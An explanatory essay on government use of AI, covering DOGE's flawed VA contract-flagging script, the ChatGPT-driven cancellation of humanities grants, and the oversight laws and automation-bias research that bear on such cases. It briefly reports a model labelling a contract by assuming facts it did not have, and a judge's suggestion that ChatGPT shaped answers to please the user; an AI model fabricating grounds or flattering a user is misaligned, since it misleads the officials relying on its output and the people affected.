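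The opening pages of a contract contain little more than a summary. Lavingia said he had to use an older model because VA already had a contract for it. That model could take in much less text than newer ones, but he could have split each contract into parts and run the model on every part. This would have taken longer but needed no new software.

### How the model was told to judge necessity

The Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints ProPublica's analysis and includes the instructions Lavingia gave the model. He told it to spare "direct patient care", such as a bedside nurse, and consultants VA needed and couldn't replace with its own staff. He told it to flag services "multiple layers removed from veterans care", work that employees could easily take over, and anything related to DEI. Long lists of examples followed.

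Lavingia didn't give the model the information it needed to apply these criteria, such as how a hospital runs, what VA's employees could do and which contracts the law requires. ProPublica found that nearly every justification used some form of the phrase "direct patient care", and that a third included the claim that VA could do the work in-house. The model flagged several contracts for internet service because connectivity is far removed from clinical care, although a modern hospital can't treat patients without it. The in-house criterion also made little sense during a hiring freeze, when VA was planning to cut about 80,000 jobs. Lavingia acknowledged to ProPublica that outside firms might be better placed to do some of the work.

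Some instructions conflicted. Lavingia told the model to spare the maintenance of critical medical equipment, but he also listed as munchable "healthcare technology management", the term hospitals use for looking after medical devices.

The model had almost no information about one contract, for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. On the first pass it entered "not found" for every detail. On the second it still labelled the contract munchable, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services", though the contract itself described the lifts as critical safety devices. Lavingia had allowed the answer "N/A" only for modifications to existing contracts, so the model had no label for a contract it couldn't judge. Models tested on Colorado's unemployment rules also decided cases with missing facts, but did so less often once researchers told them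 to withhold a decision.

The instructions also included three clarifications "based on past analysis errors", each of which required the model to flag something it had previously left unflagged. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. The clarifications corrected only omissions, so they made the list longer but not necessarily more accurate. If the team had also looked for contracts that the model flagged wrongly, it might have found the ceiling lifts.

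### A thousand contracts worth $34 million each

The model gave a value of $34 million for each of about 1,100 contracts, some of which were actually worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found that the model sometimes read an outdated version of a contract or picked an irrelevant number from the page.

This error was among the easiest to catch. If 1,100 contracts were worth $34 million each, they would total about $37 billion, roughly a tenth of the $350 billion a year that Lavingia gives for the whole department. Sorting the spreadsheet by value would have shown the same figure over a thousand times. The task was also unnecessary, because the correct values are in public databases such as USASpending. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the errors. That may be true, but a reviewer who sees a $35,000 contract listed at $34 million before the correction has a strong reason to examine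 it first.

### What happened to the flagged contracts

The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. By June 2025, VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in total, but it had not given members of Congress the details they asked for. ProPublica confirmed that at least two dozen of the cancelled contracts were on DOGE's list. One was for maintaining a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, and another was for analysing blood samples in a VA research project.

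Lavingia and VA both say that people made the decisions. Lavingia said he passed the list to VA employees and that no contract was cancelled "without human review". He also said he would never recommend running his code and simply following its output. VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. He called the exercise a "commonsense precedent".

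The numbers partly support this defence. VA had cancelled at most about 30% of the flagged contracts, even if all 600 cancelled contracts were on the list, and about 1% if only the two dozen were. It had therefore not cancelled everything on the list, though it may have cancelled more later.

The same figures can't show how much the list influenced VA. The 2,000 flagged contracts were about 2.6% of VA's 76,000, so if officials had ignored the list, about 16 of the 600 cancelled contracts would have been on it by chance. ProPublica found at least two dozen, which is not far above that, but it had no complete list of cancellations, and the true number could be in the hundreds. DOGE had also begun picking out contracts before Lavingia arrived, so his script may have played no part in some of the 600 cancellations.

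The claim that the reviews were careful has less support. VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, before the script, some had only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. Those examples show how DOGE's reviews had worked at VA, not how staff checked the model's list. In ProPublica's report on two senators' request for an investigation, Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said VA's refusal to share information left no confidence that it had done the necessary work. VA could answer him by publishing the flagged contracts with the reviewers' decisions and reasons.

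### One question to ChatGPT about 1,162 grants

Much more is known about the humanities grants, because the grantees sued and obtained emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. Colleen McMahon, the federal judge in New York who decided the case, sets out the evidence in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

NEH's own staff made the first list. Under the president's orders against DEI and "gender ideology", they reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, first met the agency's leaders on 12 March 2025. Neither had managed grants or worked in government before joining the administration.

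Fox then gave ChatGPT the short spreadsheet descriptions of grants that the staff had rated "not applicable". For each one he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and give a reason in fewer than 120 characters total. According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a joint brief by the plaintiffs, he submitted 1,162 descriptions this way. He didn't define DEI, and testified that he didn't know how the model interpreted the term. Techdirt's *Turns Out The DOGE Bros Who Killed Humanities Grants Are Kinda Sensitive* reports that nobody had told him to use a language model.

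ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which a white mob killed Black Americans, because the event affected Black civil rights. It also answered "Yes" for a study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs, a project to recover damaged ancient texts attributed to Moses, and a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. For the plastics history, its reason described the industry's lobbying without connecting it to diversity, and ended with the hashtag "#DEI".

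Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings in a single list of 1,057 "DEI" grants, including some that staff had rated only medium or low. He and Cavanaugh hadn't read the applications, the expert reviews or the projects' websites. Cavanaugh testified that he considered the spreadsheet descriptions thorough.

### A reviewer who found errors and was overruled

Michael McDonald, then NEH's acting chair, reviewed the list. He didn't know that ChatGPT had written the reasons, but he could see that some of them didn't support the label. On 1 April he wrote to Fox about the projects his staff had rated "not applicable", saying "we think these projects are harmless when it comes to promoting DEI". He recommended continuing to fund projects whose stated reason showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects".

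Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected the recommendation. Most cancellations went out over the next two days, in letters that DOGE staff wrote and sent from an address outside NEH's usual system. The letters carried McDonald's typed signature, which he had not added himself.

McDonald's review was an imperfect test of the tool because he had only the short reasons and descriptions, and Fox had pressed him the day before by claiming to be "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later admitted that no such pressure had come from the White House and called the claim a "time pressure tactic". McDonald still noticed that the reasons didn't support the cancellations. Better training in checking AI output would not have changed the outcome, because he had no power to take a grant off the list.

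The grantees couldn't correct the errors either. The letters they received mentioned the president's agenda and the agency's priorities, but not DEI or ChatGPT. The recipient of the plastics grant could not object to a false description of the project without knowing about it.

### The defence in court

The government argued that the cancellations lawfully carried out the president's orders. It also maintained that McDonald had made the final decision, and he testified that he was "the final decider". McMahon rejected that claim because McDonald had written otherwise in his own email and couldn't explain why some grants weren't cancelled.

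According to SDNY Blog, which quotes the ruling, the government also argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out context in the descriptions and "inform DEI rationale". McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and wrote that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". An official who chooses a tool and acts on its output is therefore responsible for the result.

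On 7 May 2026 the judge ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* (Reader Supported News) reports that she ordered the government to rescind the letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately. NEH has begun restoring the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. A separate appeal concerns the closure of NEH's offices and programmes, not the cancelled grants. It was due to be argued on 29 May, according to ACLS (2026).

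The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and none of them mentioned AI. The court learned about the use of ChatGPT only after McMahon ordered the government to search again and it produced about 3,700 more documents.

### Which counts are disputed

News reports and court papers give several totals for the humanities grants, but most of them count different things. Cavanaugh's first spreadsheet, on 12 March, listed 1,295 grants with about $322 million unspent. Fox submitted 1,162 grant descriptions to ChatGPT. The list of 1,057 "DEI" grants includes those that staff had flagged, so 1,057 is not the number of grants for which ChatGPT answered "Yes". The plaintiffs count 1,477 cancelled grants, while McMahon usually writes "more than 1,400", worth over $100 million.

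Accounts differ on the role of a keyword list that Fox made before he met NEH's leaders. The list included "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and he used it to sort grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". According to the plaintiffs' brief, Fox claims he discarded that list and didn't use it for the cancellations, but McMahon counts keyword searches among the methods DOGE used to select grants.

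Nobody outside VA knows how many of its nearly 600 cancellations began with a flag from the script.

### Where somebody could have caught an error

| Step | Veterans Affairs | Humanities endowment | A check that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Spare "direct patient care" and flag work that employees could do | Ask whether the grant relates "at all" to DEI | Experts try the wording on cases they already know well |
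| Input | First 10,000 characters of the contract | Short description from a spreadsheet | Use the whole contract or the grant application |
| Output | Label, reason and contract value | "Yes" or "No" and a very short reason | Compare values with public data, and read the reasons |
| Review | Several reviews, according to VA | Acting chair objected and DOGE overruled him | Give reviewers power to remove items, and record their reasons |
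| Cancellation | Nearly 600 contracts, an unknown share of them flagged | 1,477 grants, with near-identical letters | Tell recipients the specific reason and allow time to reply |

Earlier checks would have taken the least work. A contracting officer shown 50 of the script's results would probably have spotted the internet contracts in an afternoon, and could have changed the instructions before the model processed thousands more. By the last step, VA or NEH would have had to deal with each supplier or grantee separately.

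### The model, the question and the policy

Some of the errors can be attributed to the model. A better model would probably have extracted the right contract values. It would also have been more likely to follow Lavingia's instruction to spare compliance audits, many of which the older model flagged as "soft services". The answer about the plastics industry was also the model's mistake, since no ordinary meaning of DEI covers lobbying over building codes.

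A better model wouldn't have helped much with the Colfax documentary. Fox asked whether each project related "at all" to DEI, and a film about racist violence and civil rights arguably does. A more careful prompt would have asked whether the project promoted a particular practice, and would have supplied a definition and the full application. At VA, the instruction to flag work remote from patient care encouraged the model to flag work that patient care depends on. Lavingia's list of "munchable" services also included research, so the model could have followed his instructions exactly and still flagged the contract for analysing blood samples.

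McMahon suggests another explanation for ChatGPT's strange reasons. The model may have treated Fox's repeated requests as a sign that he wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and produced answers to suit him. Language models do tend to agree with users, but Fox's question asked for a factual answer and didn't mention cancellation. The words "at all" and the missing definition are a simpler explanation for most of the examples. Researchers could test her explanation by giving the model the same descriptions in separate conversations, using neutral wording in some and asking for reasons to keep the grant in others.

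The largest failure at NEH came from the policy. Even if the model had identified DEI projects perfectly, cancelling their grants for that reason would have conflicted with the agency's founding law, which directs it to support work reflecting the country's diversity, including minority cultures. DOGE would also still have lacked the legal power to cancel grants. An agency that responded to the ruling only by buying a better model or writing a better question could break the law again, even if the model made fewer obvious mistakes.

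VA's position is different because a department may legitimately look for contracts it doesn't need. That aim was at least compatible with a careful review, though the 30-day deadline made one unlikely. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who examined the instructions for ProPublica, also thought they reflected an assumption that contracts are almost inherently wasteful. A model given that assumption and asked to find waste will tend to find it, and its list can then appear to confirm the assumption.

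### Deference or justification

Some officials defer to a tool, while others use it to justify decisions they have already made. Both can produce the same spreadsheet, with an AI-written reason beside every cancelled item. An investigator can tell them apart by checking what officials did when the tool's answer didn't support cancellation. If officials at NEH had deferred to ChatGPT, they would usually have kept a grant when it answered "No."

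DOGE usually cancelled grants even when they had not been flagged as DEI. The plaintiffs' brief says that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged roughly 400 grants from the Biden years. DOGE treated these as wasteful unless they suited the new administration. About 40 survived, many of them for archives such as the papers of George Washington, and Cavanaugh testified that no grant related to DEI could be among them. DOGE therefore cancelled all of the grants labelled DEI and about 90% of the others, so the label removed only a small chance of survival.

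The order of events also suggests that ChatGPT mostly supplied reasons for a decision that was already close to complete. On the day of the first meeting, before Fox had the staff ratings, Cavanaugh sent McDonald the spreadsheet of 1,295 grants, titled "Biden Grants", with a note that the unspent money could presumably be "clawed back". McDonald testified that the objective was to start with "a clean slate". Fox said the later review of grants rated "not applicable" was meant to put more of them on "the road to termination". The government's argument that ChatGPT merely informed the rationale is therefore a fairly accurate description, though it failed as a legal defence.

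Fox did defer to ChatGPT in a narrower sense, because he copied its reasons into the final list without checking them against the applications, including reasons that made no sense. Someone who only needs a reason has little incentive to check whether it is true, so using a tool to justify decisions can encourage people to defer to its individual answers.

The evidence from VA doesn't settle whether officials deferred to the model. DOGE was looking for cuts before the script existed, and its staff adjusted the instructions when the model flagged too little, which suggests that the aim of cutting contracts came first. But VA did not cancel most of the flagged contracts in the first few months, and with tens of thousands of contracts to review, the list could easily have determined which ones officials examined. They might have skipped a contract because the model didn't flag it, which would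 be deference even if they read every flagged contract with care.

VA's records could show whether the script influenced which contracts reviewers cancelled. If they cancelled flagged contracts far more often than similar unflagged ones, the script probably influenced them, especially where they repeated a wrong reason it had given. If they cancelled both at about the same rate, it made little difference. The comparison should leave out contracts that officials had chosen before 18 March, since the script can't have influenced those.

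Lavingia writes that DOGE "had no direct authority" and that agency heads made the real decisions, while letting DOGE act as the "fall guy" for unpopular ones. McMahon found nearly the reverse at NEH, where DOGE made the decisions and put the agency head's name on them. Each account could be right about its own agency. In both cases, the signature on a cancellation is poor evidence of who made the decision, and an investigator would learn more from the emails and earlier drafts of the list.

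## Laws that require a human to make the decision

An official can sign whatever a machine produces, so a signature alone doesn't show that a person made the decision. European and British data protection law therefore considers how much the official contributed. The EU's AI Act and the US federal rules set requirements for certain tools even when a person decides. By contrast, Australia is introducing a formula for disability support that staff will apply but apparently cannot overrule.

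### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing somebody a benefit clearly has such an effect. The right has exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts and for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Governments would mostly rely on the last exception.

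Because the rule includes the word "solely", an agency could try to avoid it by putting an official at the end of the process. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities tried to prevent this by requiring human review to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and sold the score to banks, which made the lending decisions. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise, nobody would have been responsible under Article 22 of the GDPR, since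 the bank hadn't calculated the score and the agency hadn't refused the loan.

The case concerned two companies, but the reasoning probably extends to a public body that acts on another organisation's risk score. It is less clear how the reasoning applies to an assistant that summarises a file without recommending anything, because a summary can determine the outcome without containing a decision for the caseworker to draw on.

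The court didn't specify how much reliance is too much. The German court that referred the case had observed that a poor score almost always led to the refusal of a consumer loan. A high rate of agreement is good evidence that the score matters, but it can't show whether officials are deferring. If a tool is right 95% of the time, a perfectly careful official will agree with it in 95% of cases, and one who never reads the file will agree in all of them. To tell them apart, an investigator has to look at the cases where the tool was wrong.

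### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the tool as well as the decision. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. Developers must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which Article 14 calls automation bias. A separate article requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

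The list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also covers systems that help officials examine asylum applications, including the reliability of evidence. A system on the list can be exempt from the duties if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. A supplier might claim this exemption for a system that summarizes asylum interviews. That claim looks weak to me, because omitting one fact can change the result, but the supplier makes the first assessment.

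Awareness is also a modest requirement. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on developers neglects causes of over-reliance in the design and the workplace, and question whether the law should regulate the risk directly. The Los Angeles experiment supports their concern, because a caseworker can know that chatbots make mistakes without knowing which answer is wrong.

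None of these duties applies yet. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, reports that an amending law has moved the start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections contain Article 14 and the duty to appoint competent overseers. Until the new date, people in the EU have to rely mainly on the GDPR and ordinary administrative law.

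### Britain and the United States

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions, in force since February 2026, treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, but the Act sets no minimum review time and doesn't require the reviewer to open the original documents.

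Failing the test has milder consequences than before. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by machine, provided they inform the person and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. An agency that wanted to prove its staff were meaningfully involved could keep the kind of audit trail proposed in the legal opinion on Britain's asylum tools.

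The US federal rules are set out in M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material or other significant effects on rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. They must also offer people an appeal or human review where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the systems, although their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

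The memorandum applies only to federal agencies, so it covers Veterans Affairs but not Colorado's adjudicators or the Los Angeles nonprofits. A later administration could also withdraw it without congressional approval.

| Rules | If an official merely signs what the tool produced | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The output counts as an automated decision and needs a legal basis and safeguards | In force since 2018 |
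| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | The decision counts as automated, so the person can demand human intervention | In force since February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The agency may have failed to appoint a competent overseer | Applies from December 2027 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The agency may have failed to provide suitable oversight | Deadline passed in April 2026 |

The European and British rules in the table mainly cover decisions about individuals. A finance ministry could let software cut a department's budget request without triggering Article 22, even if thousands of people then lost a service.

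### Australia's calculated disability budgets

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities and costs over A$50 billion a year. Under its new planning system, staff will assess a person's needs and a set of rules will turn the assessment into a budget. *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, describes the steps.

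A trained assessor talks to the participant about 12 areas of life, such as mobility and self-care, and records how often they need support and how much. A questionnaire covers their circumstances, including help from family. Some people also need one or more of 23 specialised assessments, such as one for a wheelchair. Rules then convert the answers into 18 categories of support, and the method for calculating the money varies by category. Complex home modifications need a quote, behaviour support has set funding levels, and funding for daily help depends on the estimated hours and their cost. Another official, called a delegate, checks the assessment report and reviews the budget when approving the plan.

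These are formulas rather than language model outputs. Suppose an assessment leads to 14 hours of help a week at a hypothetical price of A$70 an hour. The annual budget is A$50,960. If the person needs 20 hours, it should be A$72,800. The arithmetic would be correct in both cases, so checking it would not reveal the A$21,840 shortfall.

The case for such a method is reasonable. The government says decisions are inconsistent and disputes are more common because the current system has no standard assessment, and a formula should at least give two people with the same recorded needs the same money. But it also repeats any mistake in the formula for everyone whose needs it misjudges.

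### What Parliament enacted

Parliament passed the legal basis for the new planning system in 2024 and amended it in 2026. The 2026 law also lets the head of the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), which runs the scheme, arrange for computers to make certain decisions, mostly about payments. The agency processes over 660,000 claims a day, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), and couldn't do so by hand.

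If an automated decision involves judgement, the agency must publish rules that reduce the decision to fixed outcomes for objective circumstances. For example, a computer might approve a cheap item on an agreed list, while a person considers anything that doesn't fit. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) explains an amendment that requires seven days' notice before certain automated arrangements start. The agency's head can replace a computer's decision with a better one, and the annual report must describe the kinds of decision that were wrong but doesn't have to include how many there were.

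The government left sections 32K (budgets) and 32L (needs assessments) off the list. According to the memorandum, the government hadn't done enough work on whether and how to automate them. The minister can add them later through an instrument that Parliament can reject. So the 2026 law did not authorise a computer to approve anyone's disability budget by itself.

That safeguard is limited because, according to the memorandum, software can perform calculations or recommend an outcome without any such authorisation. A program could therefore work out every budget as long as a delegate approved each one. The power to replace a computer's decision wouldn't help the participant in that case, since it covers only decisions that a computer has formally made.

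### Who may change the figure

In 2025, Guardian Australia reported on an NDIA staff briefing, which indicated that staff would be unable to amend the calculated budgets. The briefing also said that the Administrative Review Tribunal, which hears appeals, could only send a plan back for another assessment. *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts* (Lyons, 2025) reported that executives had confirmed to a Senate hearing that most participants would no longer be able to appeal externally against their total funding.

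The government later described the tribunal's powers more broadly. *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026) says the tribunal "stands in the shoes" of the original decision-maker. The tribunal can consider whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether the delegate applied the rules correctly. It can also arrange a replacement assessment, which may lead to a higher or lower budget.

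The two accounts disagree about what the tribunal can do itself, but under both, neither staff nor the tribunal has a general power to keep the assessment and replace the calculated sum because it is too low. They can correct the inputs or a misapplied rule. The 2026 law makes it harder to challenge a sum for being too low, because it allows the formula to produce less than the support costs and to cap the funding for particular supports.

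There are limited exceptions. The rules will adjust budgets for circumstances such as living in a remote area, and staff will be able to vary a plan in a crisis, though they will calculate the extra amount under the same rules. The Senate added a discretion to reduce a budget if the person has since received compensation. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) describes this discretion as very narrow.

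The Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, warned senators that the bill's automation powers contain "hidden limitations" on internal and external review. The budget rules raise a separate problem. The law gives the delegate no power to reject the budget figure, so telling them to think critically and not over-rely on it would achieve little. A participant's best protection is the accuracy of the assessment and of the formula, which the agency is still testing through mock assessments.

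The draft rules could still change the position. Public consultation on them closed on 14 October 2026, and the department planned to release full drafts later in the year. The government had intended to start the transition in mid-2026, but NDIA's *Securing the NDIS for future generations* announced a delay until 1 April 2027. Adults will move first, and the transition should finish by December 2030. The memorandum gives October 2027 as the start of an independent review of the changes, but the July fact sheet gives 2029. If the review starts in October 2027, reviewers will have only about six months of the new budgets to examine.

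Barrett's *AI in the NDIS* points out that from 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in programs that make or substantially assist significant decisions. Participants may then learn more about the software, but a privacy policy won't explain why one person's budget fell.

European law might treat such budgets differently. The AI Act probably wouldn't cover a calculation that follows only rules written by people, because its definition of AI is meant to exclude ordinary software. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't exclude such software, but a court would have to decide whether the assessor's interview counted as human involvement in the decision or only supplied the data.

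### Experiments on human review

Apart from Australia's budget rules, most of these laws assume that a person who can reject the machine's output will sometimes do so for good reasons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested this assumption in three Dutch experiments, described in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They designed the experiments before officials had language model assistants, so the advice was a prediction rather than a fluent written answer.

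Participants decided whether a school should keep employing certain teachers. They received a prediction about the teachers, which the researchers told them came from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other evidence that gave them reason to doubt it. If people defer especially to machines, participants should have followed the prediction more often when it was attributed to the algorithm.

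Participants did not follow the algorithm's advice more than the expert's in any of the three experiments, which involved 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants. This is fairly strong evidence against a special deference to algorithms in this task. It doesn't show that people relied on the advice to the right degree, because they could have trusted both the algorithm and the expert too much. The Dutch participants also had conflicting evidence, which the Los Angeles caseworkers usually lacked.

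The second experiment also varied whether the prediction matched an ethnic stereotype. Participants were more likely to follow negative advice about a teacher from a minority, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. Human review could therefore make a tool's results less fair. Suppose a tool wrongly flags ten majority claimants and ten minority claimants. If reviewers correct eight of the errors about majority claimants but only four of those about minority claimants, two majority claimants and six minority claimants will remain wrongly flagged.

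The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used a risk model with discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the general public in other ways. Repeating the experiment now, when the scandal is less recent, would help distinguish between these explanations.

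Other studies suggest that reviewers' own views affect how they use AI recommendations. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), a survey experiment with 124 Dutch police officers, found that officers trusted and followed AI recommendations more when these agreed with their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations didn't increase trust. Officers with good intuition might catch many errors this way, but they would also reject recommendations that could have corrected their own mistakes.

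The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later ran a larger experiment with about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy, who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. The participants worked in human resources and banking, not government, but the result is directly relevant to the AI Act, which relies on people like them to notice such faults. For officials who decide claims with a language model's help, the best evidence from a controlled trial is still the small Colorado study.

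### Does oversight legitimise bad tools?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 such policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some preserve the official's discretion, and others require meaningful human input. Green argues that all of them depend on abilities that people mostly lack. In the studies he reviews, people often struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy, fail to correct its errors and override it in biased ways.

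His second argument is that an agency can answer criticism of a faulty tool by promising that a person will make the final decision, which helps it adopt a tool it might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. When the tool later causes harm, the blame can fall on a junior official who missed the error instead of on the managers who bought the software. On this view, a weak oversight rule can be worse than none because it reassures people without protecting them.

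Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to approve the algorithm. This could delay useful tools, and an agency with a backlog might reasonably object that its existing decisions are no better and that nobody has tested them as carefully.

The main reply is that review can work, but only under good conditions. Allegheny County's call workers, for instance, often overrode miscalculated risk scores when they had other evidence about the family. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, control over their own attention and actions, and the right intentions. A caseworker therefore needs the authority to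 disagree, the original sources and enough time to read them.

Green's evidence doesn't rule this out, because many of the experiments he cites gave people little information or training. But the reply doesn't refute his second argument, since an agency can promise good conditions without providing them. The humanities endowment's acting chair had no power to save the grants, but would have satisfied a rule that only required "a human" to review them.

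The practical disagreement is therefore about proof that officials catch the assistant's errors. An agency could supply it by planting errors in the assistant's output and counting how many officials find. It should run this test at normal workloads, because giving officials enough time to check costs money and the agency may not do so in everyday work. If an assistant saves 20 minutes per case and a proper check takes 15, the agency gains five. If it has already cut staff expecting to gain all 20, the remaining officials can meet their targets only by skipping most of the check.
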